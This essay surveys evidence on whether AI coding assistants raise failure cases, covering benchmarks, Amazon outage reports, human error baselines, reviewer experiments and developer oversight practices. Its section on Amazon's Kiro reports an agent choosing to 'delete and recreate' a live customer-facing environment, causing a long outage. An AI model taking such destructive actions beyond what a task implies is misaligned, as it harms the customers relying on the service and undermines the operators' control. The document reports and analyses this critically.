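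Three open models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B) accounted for the rise in unsafe actions. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 were about as safe controlling the robot as in chat. What the open models say in chat is therefore a poor guide to what they raise while doing a job. The 32% may be somewhat too high, because the researcher's classifier saw less of the model's output in the step-by-step episodes. Mentions that appeared only in the model's reasoning also counted, so the operator may have received fewer warnings than these figures suggest.

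In one of Imbue's cases, a Claude agent that hadn't been asked to find faults added a feature to a network tool and passed 22 of 23 tests. Claude Code Review, which was asked to find faults, started afresh and found two issues, and fixing them brought the score to 23. A Claude model could evidently find the fault when it looked for it. But Imbue chose this example, and the reviewer had its own instructions and tools, so the request to find faults wasn't the only difference between the two.

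Even without a proper pair of prompted and unprompted results, the prompted rate sets a rough ceiling on what a model will volunteer. If the best reviewer finds 33% of the defects in CR-Bench when asked, a model of similar ability that volunteered everything it could find would still leave about two thirds unmentioned. In Li and colleagues' mathematics problems, by contrast, an instruction to check was enough for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to report most of the errors. The models and problems are very different, but the contrast makes sense because finding a defect in a large program may take knowledge the reviewer doesn't have.

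CR-Bench could supply the missing comparison between the defects a model finds when asked and those it raises unasked. A researcher could give a model each of the 174 pull requests with an ordinary task, such as extending the new function, and count how often it fixed or mentioned the known defect. The same model would then review the same requests. If it caught 33% of the defects when asked and 10% when not, and its reviews included every defect it had caught unasked, the margin of error on the 23-point gap would be about 6 points. Measuring false alarms would also require corrected versions of the same code.

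## Deployed software: incident reports, company records and surveys

An incident report can show that a particular kind of failure happens in real systems. If the shop published a report on its double charges, readers would learn how a retry can charge customers twice, but not how often assistants write such retries or whether a human programmer would have done better. Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the changes that caused no trouble, and companies rarely publish that number.

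If assistants help with 80% of a company's changes, you would expect them to be involved in 80% of its outages even if they made outages no more or less likely.

### An agent deletes an environment

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had contributed to it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

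Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts.

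These accounts are mostly compatible. The agent's permissions allowed it to delete a live environment, and the agent chose to do so. Either tighter permissions or a more cautious plan would have prevented the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have given the same command, but a person might not have done so, because a request to fix something in a running service normally implies that the service should keep running.

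TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, treats the deletion as fact. No public account reveals whether Kiro told the engineer that Cost Explorer would go down. The incident is a serious example of an agent not raising an unhappy path if Kiro gave no warning, but a failure of supervision if it did and the engineer agreed.

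Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's objection that this fits poorly with the explanation of user error seems weak, because a second person's approval is also the usual remedy for a human engineer with too many permissions.

The dispute over a second incident is sharper. Amazon employees told the Financial Times about an outage involving Amazon Q Developer, a different AI tool. Amazon told the press that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", so it seems to accept that something happened. Its own post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the fault was in an internal system.

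### Advice from an outdated wiki

In early March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's retail site couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). At the time, Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage lasted six hours and was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week.

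Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note that named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. IT Brew quotes the note as describing this as a use of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

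Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that the cause of even this incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error affect more than it should have.

Amazon's reply and the note could both be accurate, since much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what they describe. The reply covers one week's outages, while the note described a pattern over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a wider category than "AI-written code", because it includes changes that an engineer types by hand after taking an assistant's bad advice. What happened in the earlier months remains unclear.

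The Financial Times and Amazon contradict each other on one point. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Amazon also says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

The wiki incident fits the explanation that models miss failures because the relevant facts are not in the material they are working from. The wiki presumably described an older version of the system, and the tool passed this on as advice about the current one. A careful colleague might have warned that the page was old and suggested checking the live settings first. Amazon has published nothing that shows whether the tool did so.

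The March outages can't provide a rate either. If AI tools played a part in one of the four high-severity incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of such incidents involving AI tools runs from under 1% to about 81%. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon provided no data that would let anyone check. Quinn is scathing about Amazon's replies but doesn't think the outages were unusually frequent or severe, though he has no figures either.

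Counting entries in an incident database wouldn't fill the gap, because such a count mostly measures press coverage and the entries can contain disputed claims. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated", states as fact that poor review of AI-generated code disrupted both the online store and AWS. Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved and that AWS was affected. The database's entry on Kiro, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), calls the agent's changes "unauthorized", but the Financial Times reported that the engineers had allowed them.

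### A much larger outage without an AI tool

AWS had a far more damaging failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The fault was in conventional automation, and the summary does not mention AI tools.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. To reach it, they look up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive the traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Here are the events in order, with two of the Enactors labelled A and B:

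1. A checks that its plan is newer than the one in use and starts applying it, but it runs into unusual delays and has to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans, and B quickly applies one of the newest.
3. B begins a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
4. A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces B's plan with its own old one. The check it made in step 1 is now out of date.
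5. B's clean-up deletes A's plan because it is so old. The main address now leads nowhere.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

This failure closely resembles the double charge, which also begins with a slow component and a sensible retry. A's plan was the newer one when A checked, but no longer was when A applied it. Testing one Enactor by itself would not have revealed the problem.

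Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half. AWS also rents out servers, and the program that manages the physical machines must hold a current lease on each one before it can start new servers there. These leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, which took so long that the renewals timed out and joined the queue again. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this and had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the program.

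The failure of AWS's support site is even more relevant here, because its designers had handled one unhappy path but missed a closely related one. They made the site bypass the system that supplies account data whenever a request to it failed. During the outage, that system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

The company that made these mistakes also publishes guidance on retries and timeouts, so people, too, can know about such failures and still not handle them. But one outage is weak evidence of how often human engineers fail, just as the Kiro incident is for agents.

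### Mishandled errors before coding agents

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) provide a better human baseline in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, which covers software written long before coding agents existed. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, including HBase, Redis and Hadoop's file system. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

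In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler did nothing or only logged a message, shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors, or still contained a comment such as "TODO". In another 23%, the handling was so wrong that any test that ran those lines would have exposed it. Simple tests could have caught both groups, which together make up 58% of the catastrophic failures.

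Of all 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event, and in most of those the order of events mattered. One example comes from Hadoop's file system, which keeps copies of each block of data on several machines. A user uploads a block when only one storage machine is running, and the system records that version 100 of the block must be copied later. The user then adds to the block, which becomes version 101, but the record isn't updated. When a second machine joins, the system sends the first a request to copy version 100 across. The first machine has only version 101 and rejects the request, so the data stays on a single machine, where one fault could destroy it.

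Uploading, adding to a file and starting a machine are all routine events. 90% of the failures needed no more than three events, and 98% could be reproduced on three machines or fewer. The number of possible combinations is therefore less of a concern, because a tester can find most of these failures without trying long sequences on a large cluster.

The 92% is the share of catastrophic failures that involved mishandled errors, not the chance that a piece of error handling is wrong. The systems were mature, and years of testing had probably removed many of the faults on their happy paths. With only 48 cases, the margin of error on the 58% is about 14 percentage points, and 21 of the cases came from HBase. Yuan and colleagues used databases of software bugs, which tend to leave out misconfigurations, so they would probably have missed an incident like the one Amazon describes in its reply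 about Kiro.

Even so, the study suggests that neglect of unhappy paths is not unique to language models. Programmers were leaving error handlers empty in 2014, and some of that code has presumably ended up in models' training data.

Yuan and colleagues turned the three crude patterns into an automatic checker called Aspirator. They estimated that it would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures if developers had used it and fixed what it found. In nine systems it flagged 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, of which developers confirmed or fixed 143. A tool like this applies the same rules every time without being prompted, but it finds only the patterns in those rules. A rule against empty handlers would miss the earlier version of `already_paid` with four guards, whose handler returns "not paid" and so is not empty.

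### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's Office programs stopped working for many customers, and soon afterwards the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights in the United States for several hours. Many people blamed AI-written code.

As of 1 December, nobody had publicly traced either outage to such code. According to Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?*, officials blamed the FAA's failure on newly installed fibre-optic cable. Although both writers are prominent critics of the AI industry, they think the real connection is "likely murkier and less exciting".

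Hanna and Muldowney suspect that companies have cut staff and rushed out features while putting off maintenance, and have lost the people who knew how the old systems worked. If so, AI could contribute to outages even when it didn't write the code that fails. The idea is plausible, but Hanna and Muldowney have no evidence from inside either organisation. They also doubt that private companies will ever publish a full explanation, which would leave the Microsoft case unresolved indefinitely.

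### Twice as many changes

Company records have an advantage over incident reports because they also include the changes that went well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

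The company reached the target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the goal was announced. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI tools and kept rising as they gained experience. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

On code quality, Vaughan (2026) summarised the July version of the study in a blog post, also called *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, and reported that merge and revert rates held steady. (A revert undoes a merged change.) The abstract of the November version no longer mentions this result, and it describes the size of the effect on output as uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random.

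If the revert rate did hold steady, that is evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is full of obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence about subtle ones. Developers revert a change when somebody notices the damage soon and connects it to that change. A double charge in 0.2% of orders might go unnoticed for weeks, and by then a developer would more likely add an idempotency key than undo the retry that caused it. That repair would appear in the records as another merged bug fix. He and colleagues found that the additional pull requests were skewed towards features and bug fixes. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults that the tools had introduced, though developers may equally have been fixing old bugs they never had time for.

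A steady revert rate also means more reverts in total as a team makes more changes. A team that reverts 2% of its changes will undo 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000, and the total is what affects its customers. Meanwhile, the load on each human reviewer at the company doubled, so reviewers may have been less likely to notice a fault.

Data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, suggest the opposite. The company followed 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams as they went from low to high use of AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that, in the company's March 2026 data, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, which would take a team from one incident per 100 pull requests to about 3.4. The teams also merged more pull requests, so their total number of incidents must have risen by even more.

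The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an incident can happen without a revert. The company that He and colleagues studied may also have had better tests than the average Faros customer. But teams that adopt AI quickly may also be making other changes, such as cutting staff or taking on riskier projects, and Faros has a commercial interest in finding problems that need measuring. Neither result separates boundary failures from other faults or shows whether an assistant had warned anyone.

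A large company could settle at least part of this by labeling each change as AI-assisted or not, tracing each incident to the change that caused it, and comparing changes of similar size and risk. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, the company would need about 23,500 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is a lot for a small firm, but the company in He and colleagues' study produced over eight times as many in 28 months.

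### Two surveys by companies that sell tools

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and covered 300 senior leaders at large American and British firms in July and August. All the firms develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, so they are likely customers for Undo and a poor sample of software companies in general.

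The 81% is the share of firms with *at least one* such incident, and large firms have many incidents. Suppose a firm has 20 in six months and AI tools play some part in 8% of them. The chance that at least one of the 20 involves AI is

1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 81%

So the survey's headline figure is what you would get if AI tools had nothing to do with 92% of incidents. Probably close to 100% of the same firms would also have reported at least one incident linked to human-written code.

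"Linked to" is also vague. It could cover a fault in generated code or an engineer who followed bad advice, as at Amazon. Senior leaders can hardly know some of the survey's other figures at first hand, such as the claim that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineers fully understand it. They were better placed to judge their release cycles, which 79% said were no faster than before AI. That answer also doesn't flatter their own decision to buy the tools.

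In the other survey, published in January 2026, SonarSource, which sells a program that scans code for faults, asked 1,100 developers whether they check what AI tools write. TechTarget reports that 96% don't trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history).

Together, those figures do not establish that half of all developers knowingly let through code they distrust. A developer who studies every change to the payment code but skips the occasional spelling correction could not claim to "always" check. Many teams also review code after the commit and before release, so an unchecked commit may still get a careful reading. And almost any sensible programmer would decline to say that they trust code to be correct, including their own. Without the same two questions about code from a human colleague, the 96% and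 the 48% can't show that people treat AI code any differently.

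## How relying on an assistant changes what people check

Developers who rely on an assistant may check different things, even if they review every change it makes. A developer who writes the shop's retry by hand has to at least decide what happens when the timer runs out. A reviewer given a finished retry sees working code, perhaps with a summary of what the assistant tested, and has to think of the late reply unaided. If the assistant didn't mention late replies, the reviewer may assume they aren't a problem.

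*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found this bias in both experts and novices and found that training did little to prevent it. People stopped checking because the automation was reliably right, and they became more watchful when its reliability varied. If the same is true of coding agents, the fewer mistakes an agent makes, the less likely reviewers will be to notice those that remain.

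The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, which it can't handle. But people stay in practice by doing routine work, so the more reliable the automation is, the less often they have to step in and the less prepared they are when they do. At the shop, an agent might write every retry for a year. If a weekend outage then leaves thousands of 60-hour-old payment requests in a queue, a developer who hasn't written a retry since the agent took over has to work out which ones are safe to send.

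Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists 12 ways in which testers might rely too much on agents that write and run tests. For example, they might assume that an agent will ask for help when it needs it, or trust that a second agent did what the first one delegated to it. In Enoiu's invented example of delegation, an agent asks another to check how a system's inputs interact. The second agent reports no failures, but its evidence covers only single interactions and leaves an important scenario untested. Enoiu offers the list, which is not based on data, as a starting point for research.

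### When two checks miss the same problems

Suppose a model misses 30% of the problems in a design, and a human reviewer working alone misses 40%. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

Now suppose the reviewer reads the model's list first, concentrates on what is in it, and misses 70% of the problems that the model left unmentioned. The share that gets past both is then

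0.30 × 0.70 = 21%

These invented numbers illustrate that a second check adds much less if the first one influences it. Relying on a model can still be an improvement, since the reviewer alone would have missed 40%.

A weaker model changes that. The best reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 missed about 67% of the known defects. The table shows the share of problems that would go undetected with each model, using the same invented figures for the human reviewer.

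| | Model misses 30% | Model misses 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer works without a model | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewer and model work independently | 12% | 27% |
| Reviewer misses 70% of what the model left out | 21% | 47% |

With the weaker model, the influenced reviewer does worse than a reviewer with no model. The two reviewers do equally well when the model misses 57% of the problems (0.40 ÷ 0.70).

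Automation bias isn't the only reason a reviewer might miss so much of what a model left out. Some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem uses a formula based on Eckhardt and Lee's work on programs that fail together. For two checks, it becomes:

share both miss = (model's average miss rate × reviewer's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the problems that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the reviewer. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model and the reviewer each miss 10% of those. The other half are hard, and the model misses 50% of them and the reviewer 70%. The averages are still 30% and 40%, but the share that both miss is

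(0.10 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.70) ÷ 2 = 18%

The reviewer in this example never saw the model's answer but still missed 60% of what the model missed (0.18 ÷ 0.30). Hiding the model's list from the reviewer would therefore reduce escapes from 21% to 18%, not to 12%.

There is good evidence that people share blind spots. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming their own view loses some of whatever independence they had.

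### An experiment with 29 reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025) tested how an automated review affects the person who reads it. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience reviewed programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The programs were small, between 75 and 528 lines, and included a stopwatch and a maze generator.

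Participants each reviewed up to three different programs. They reviewed one by hand. For another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. For the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review themselves but told participants it was generated automatically, to see how people would behave with a much better tool. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind.

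| | By hand | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| All problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems kept from the supplied review (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
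| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

People who started from GPT-4's review mostly looked at the code it flagged. Each commented on about as many lines as people who reviewed by hand, but they commented on the same lines as one another, so as a group they covered less of the code. When a team assigns two reviewers to a risky change, the second adds less if both start from the same AI review.

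Reviewers using GPT-4 contributed fewer findings of their own, about 4.7 per review (11.8 − 7.1) compared with 7.7 in reviews done by hand. Part of that drop is harmless, because GPT-4 had already listed some of the problems they would have found.

GPT-4's review didn't help people find more of the serious defects. For example, GPT-4 missed a line that converted numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16). Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra problems people found by hand averaged 1.8, and the extra problems from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. So the longer reviews mostly added minor points.

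GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and people working by hand found a median of 50%. If the two had been independent, together they would have found about

42% + 58% × 50% = 71%

The reviewers found 50%, so they caught only about 14% of what GPT-4 had left out (8 of the 58 percentage points). The 14% is a rough estimate, because it mixes means with medians and assumes that reviewers kept all of GPT-4's correct findings.

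Automation bias would explain that shortfall, but so would planted problems that were hard for both GPT-4 and people. Tufano and colleagues published their data, so someone could check how often the people working by hand found the problems that GPT-4 missed. If they found about half, the problems weren't unusually hard and GPT-4's review probably distracted people, but if they found only 14%, the review did no harm.

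The experiment is too small to establish that GPT-4's review made no difference to how many planted problems people found. According to the researchers' statistical model, the review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding one. Most of the planted problems were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or a misleading comment. The programs were standalone, so the study can't show how reviewers deal with boundary failures between services.

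GPT-4 is also several generations old. People given the complete review kept nearly all of its findings, which suggests that a better model would make a large difference. But every comment in that review was correct, so this result doesn't show whether people would reject a false one. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its findings on average.

Neither kind of supplied review saved time. People still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings. Confidence hardly changed either, so reviewers apparently didn't feel the automated review had made their own more complete.

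### Losing the skills that review requires

An older experiment by Perry and colleagues did find false confidence. Ghanem reports that programmers who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The assistant was an early one, so the result is weak evidence of how secure code is today. It is still a useful warning that people can become more confident in their code while its quality falls. The participants' confidence may have changed, when that of the 29 reviewers didn't, because they were writing code with the assistant's help rather than reviewing a finished program.

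Bainbridge's argument assumes that people had the skills and then lost practice, but a new developer may never acquire them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI use impaired these developers' understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging, and didn't make them significantly more efficient on average.

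Reading code and debugging are skills a reviewer of an agent's work needs. But learning a new library is a special case. A developer who has handled late replies for ten years already knows what to look for, and these experiments don't show that using an assistant would make that developer forget it. The results are more worrying for a team whose junior developers use an agent for every unfamiliar library and later have to review its code.

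### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most were experienced programmers, and all but one used agents several times a week. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers began supervising the agent before it wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete, then worked out a plan with it, sometimes writing the most important lines themselves. Few watched the agent while it worked. The developers reviewed the result at the end, and they talked about this review most.

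They found that review hard, mainly because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time just trying to change a font size. There was also a lot of code, and after each correction they asked for, they felt they had to reread all of it because the agent might have changed something else. Planning was difficult too, because they couldn't tell in advance which details were too obvious to mention and which the agent would miss.

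To cope, they used four shortcuts. The table shows how each could let the shop's double charge through.

| Shortcut | How the double charge could get through |
|---|---|
| Approve the plan and assume that the agent followed it | The plan is to retry failed payments, and the code does that |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Both services pass their tests |
| Skim the code, the summary or the agent's reasons | The problem is a missing key, so there is nothing to catch the eye |
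| Trust the agent with unfamiliar technology | A developer new to the payment library may not know that it accepts a key |

These shortcuts are sensible when there is too much to read, and Dhanorkar and colleagues defend them as necessary. Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and another checked an agent's changes to existing code more closely than a person's. They were less strict when the agent was building a prototype. One developer, though, had released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

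The developers' habit of dividing work into small pieces may be a bigger problem for systems-level reasoning. They did this to test and review each piece separately, which probably helps them catch mistakes inside a piece, but boundary failures arise between pieces. One developer tried to prevent such failures by specifying exactly what each function would receive and return. That would stop many mismatches, but it would prevent the shop's double charge only if the specification also covered repeated requests.

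Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes are getting more alike as the models become more capable.

Interviews like these can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or how many faults it lets through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks in 2025, and watching an agent work may matter more when it runs for hours.

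Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests from early 2024 and spring 2026 in the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code.

Multiplying the two changes (2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3) suggests that reviewers wrote slightly more comments than before but spread them over far more code. The calculation is crude because it combines a median for contributors with a rate for all pull requests. The formal review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. So most changes by regular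 contributors still got a human review, but with fewer comments for the amount of code.

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding. Automatic checks may now catch the small mistakes that people used to comment on, and some generated code may be too repetitive to need much discussion. But some developers say they read less code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

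### Architects and approval by habit

Software architects decide how to divide a system into components and what those components may expect of one another, so they are well placed to prevent boundary failures. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion with 22 people at a conference in Germany in July 2026. The discussion is evidence of opinion, partly from academics, since 12 of the 18 people who filled in a questionnaire worked at universities. Their median experience of architecture was five years.

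The group agreed that people should continue to make the main design decisions, write the rules that agents must follow, and answer for the result. One worry was *cognitive debt*, which builds up as people accept not fully understanding parts of a system they are responsible for. Van Heesch and colleagues suggest three ways this can happen. An architect may accept a proposal because it looks plausible, or think about it too briefly to remember it later. An agent may also ask for approval so often that the architect starts clicking "yes" without thinking, as many people do with cookie banners.

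One participant said that an architect who accepts a working solution from an AI never learns what the alternatives were. At the shop, a retry with a longer timer would improve the design, but customers would still sometimes pay twice. An architect who approved it might never find out about idempotency keys, which can prevent the double charges.

The participants' answer to most of these worries was to check decisions more carefully when they were more uncertain or would be harder to change. One was willing to accept something without fully understanding it if the possible damage was limited. This approach is reasonable and probably the only practical one, but it requires the architect to know what the damage could be. For example, adding a retry looks like a small, easily undone change, so someone who doesn't know that it can charge a customer twice would treat it as unimportant and approve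 it quickly.

Another participant saw no loss of responsibility in not knowing how a component works inside, as long as it is self-contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside. This approach would save a lot of reading, but the architect would miss the double charge unless they spent some of the saved time on the rules between the two services, because both look healthy from outside.

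### Do assistants leave more time for design?

Many supporters of coding agents would say that agents free up people's limited attention. If an agent writes the routine code, people can think about how the components fit together and what should happen when one of them fails.

There is some evidence that relying on an assistant shifts people's attention towards design. Some of the architects said that one person could now be responsible for a larger part of a system. They used AI to explore alternative designs and to keep records of design decisions up to date. Several also said they had become better at writing specifications, because a vague one quickly produced the wrong program. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into planning before the agent started, some of them to avoid reviewing and repairing code later. Their attention had shifted towards design,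 at least in part, but they were also compensating for agents that made inconsistent decisions when left alone.

Automated tools can also do some of the checking. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Ghanem, who reports these results, sees them as a reason to let such systems work unsupervised on suitable tasks. But every tool checks a program against a stated property or specification, and somebody still has to decide what that should be, for example that no order may be charged twice. The strongest case for assistants is therefore a division of labour in which people write down these invariants and machines look for ways to violate them.

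It is less clear that people have more time to spend. The reviewers who received an automated review saved no time, and Shen and Tamkin found no significant gain in efficiency on average. When agents do save time, a company may use it to produce more, as the firm that He and colleagues studied did, and so give its reviewers more to read.

Time and attention also matter only as a means to better designs, and a researcher could test the designs directly. Two groups could design the shop's order and payment services, one with an assistant and one without, and the researcher could count how many of 20 known failure cases each design handles. Questioning the designers a week later, without the assistant, would show whether they understood their designs. If the group with the assistant did better on both measures, the worry about cognitive debt would look exaggerated.

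### Forming a judgment first

If reading a model's review makes people focus on the code it flags, one remedy is for them to review the code first. Tufano and colleagues recommend using the automated review afterwards, as an additional check, but their experiment didn't test that order.

Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces designed to make people think before relying on a machine's answer, for example by asking for their own judgment first. Ghanem reports that these interfaces reduced over-reliance. The study covered decisions made with AI advice, where a person typically chooses between a few possible answers. A code reviewer also has to come up with the possible faults, so the benefit may not be the same.

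*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a review assistant, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, with ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Each developer reviewed two real pull requests, one with a version that began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and the other with a version that answered only when asked. The researchers recorded what the developers thought of the two versions, but not how many defects the developers found.

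The developers generally preferred to see the assistant's review first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. They were more likely to want the assistant to wait when they knew the code well. The problem with this preference is that people who don't know the code are the least able to notice what the assistant has left out, though they may also find the least by themselves. One developer thought the tool would help most with colleagues who skim a change and approve it. The earlier calculation supports this, since even a model that misses 67% of the problems is a large improvement if the reviewer would otherwise miss 90%.

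Another developer worried about being "colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else. As a compromise, this developer proposed that the assistant first explain what the code does. The developer would then look for problems, and only afterwards ask the assistant whether there were any others. This would give a reviewer the context without the list of faults. However, a summary that describes the retry as "making payments more reliable" might still discourage the reviewer from looking for harm.

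Reviewing by hand first also takes time. Manual reviews of those small programs took 42 minutes on average, and the automated review would add to that. A team with hundreds of changes a week will probably do this only for the risky ones, so it still faces the problem of recognising them.

### Reviewers independent of the builder

Another proposal is to have the code reviewed by a person or machine with no connection to whoever wrote it. The most independent form of checking in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, already requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough, because two separate companies may use the same model, or models trained on much the same data.

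Researchers have tested whether programs written by AI fail independently, but this is only indirect evidence about reviewers. In one study that Ghanem cites, coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program, and many failed on the same inputs, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Running three versions and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, a vote among five programs from different models improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Using a different company's model as a reviewer may therefore help, but less than if its errors were independent.

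A checker with fixed rules, such as Aspirator, can catch faults that a model misses, as long as its rules cover them. A person misses different faults from a model, but may miss the same ones after reading the model's review.

Ghanem proposes measuring independence instead of assuming it. A team would compare how often a reviewer misses the builder's own faults with how often the same reviewer misses faults that somebody else planted:

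ratio = miss rate on the builder's faults ÷ miss rate on planted faults

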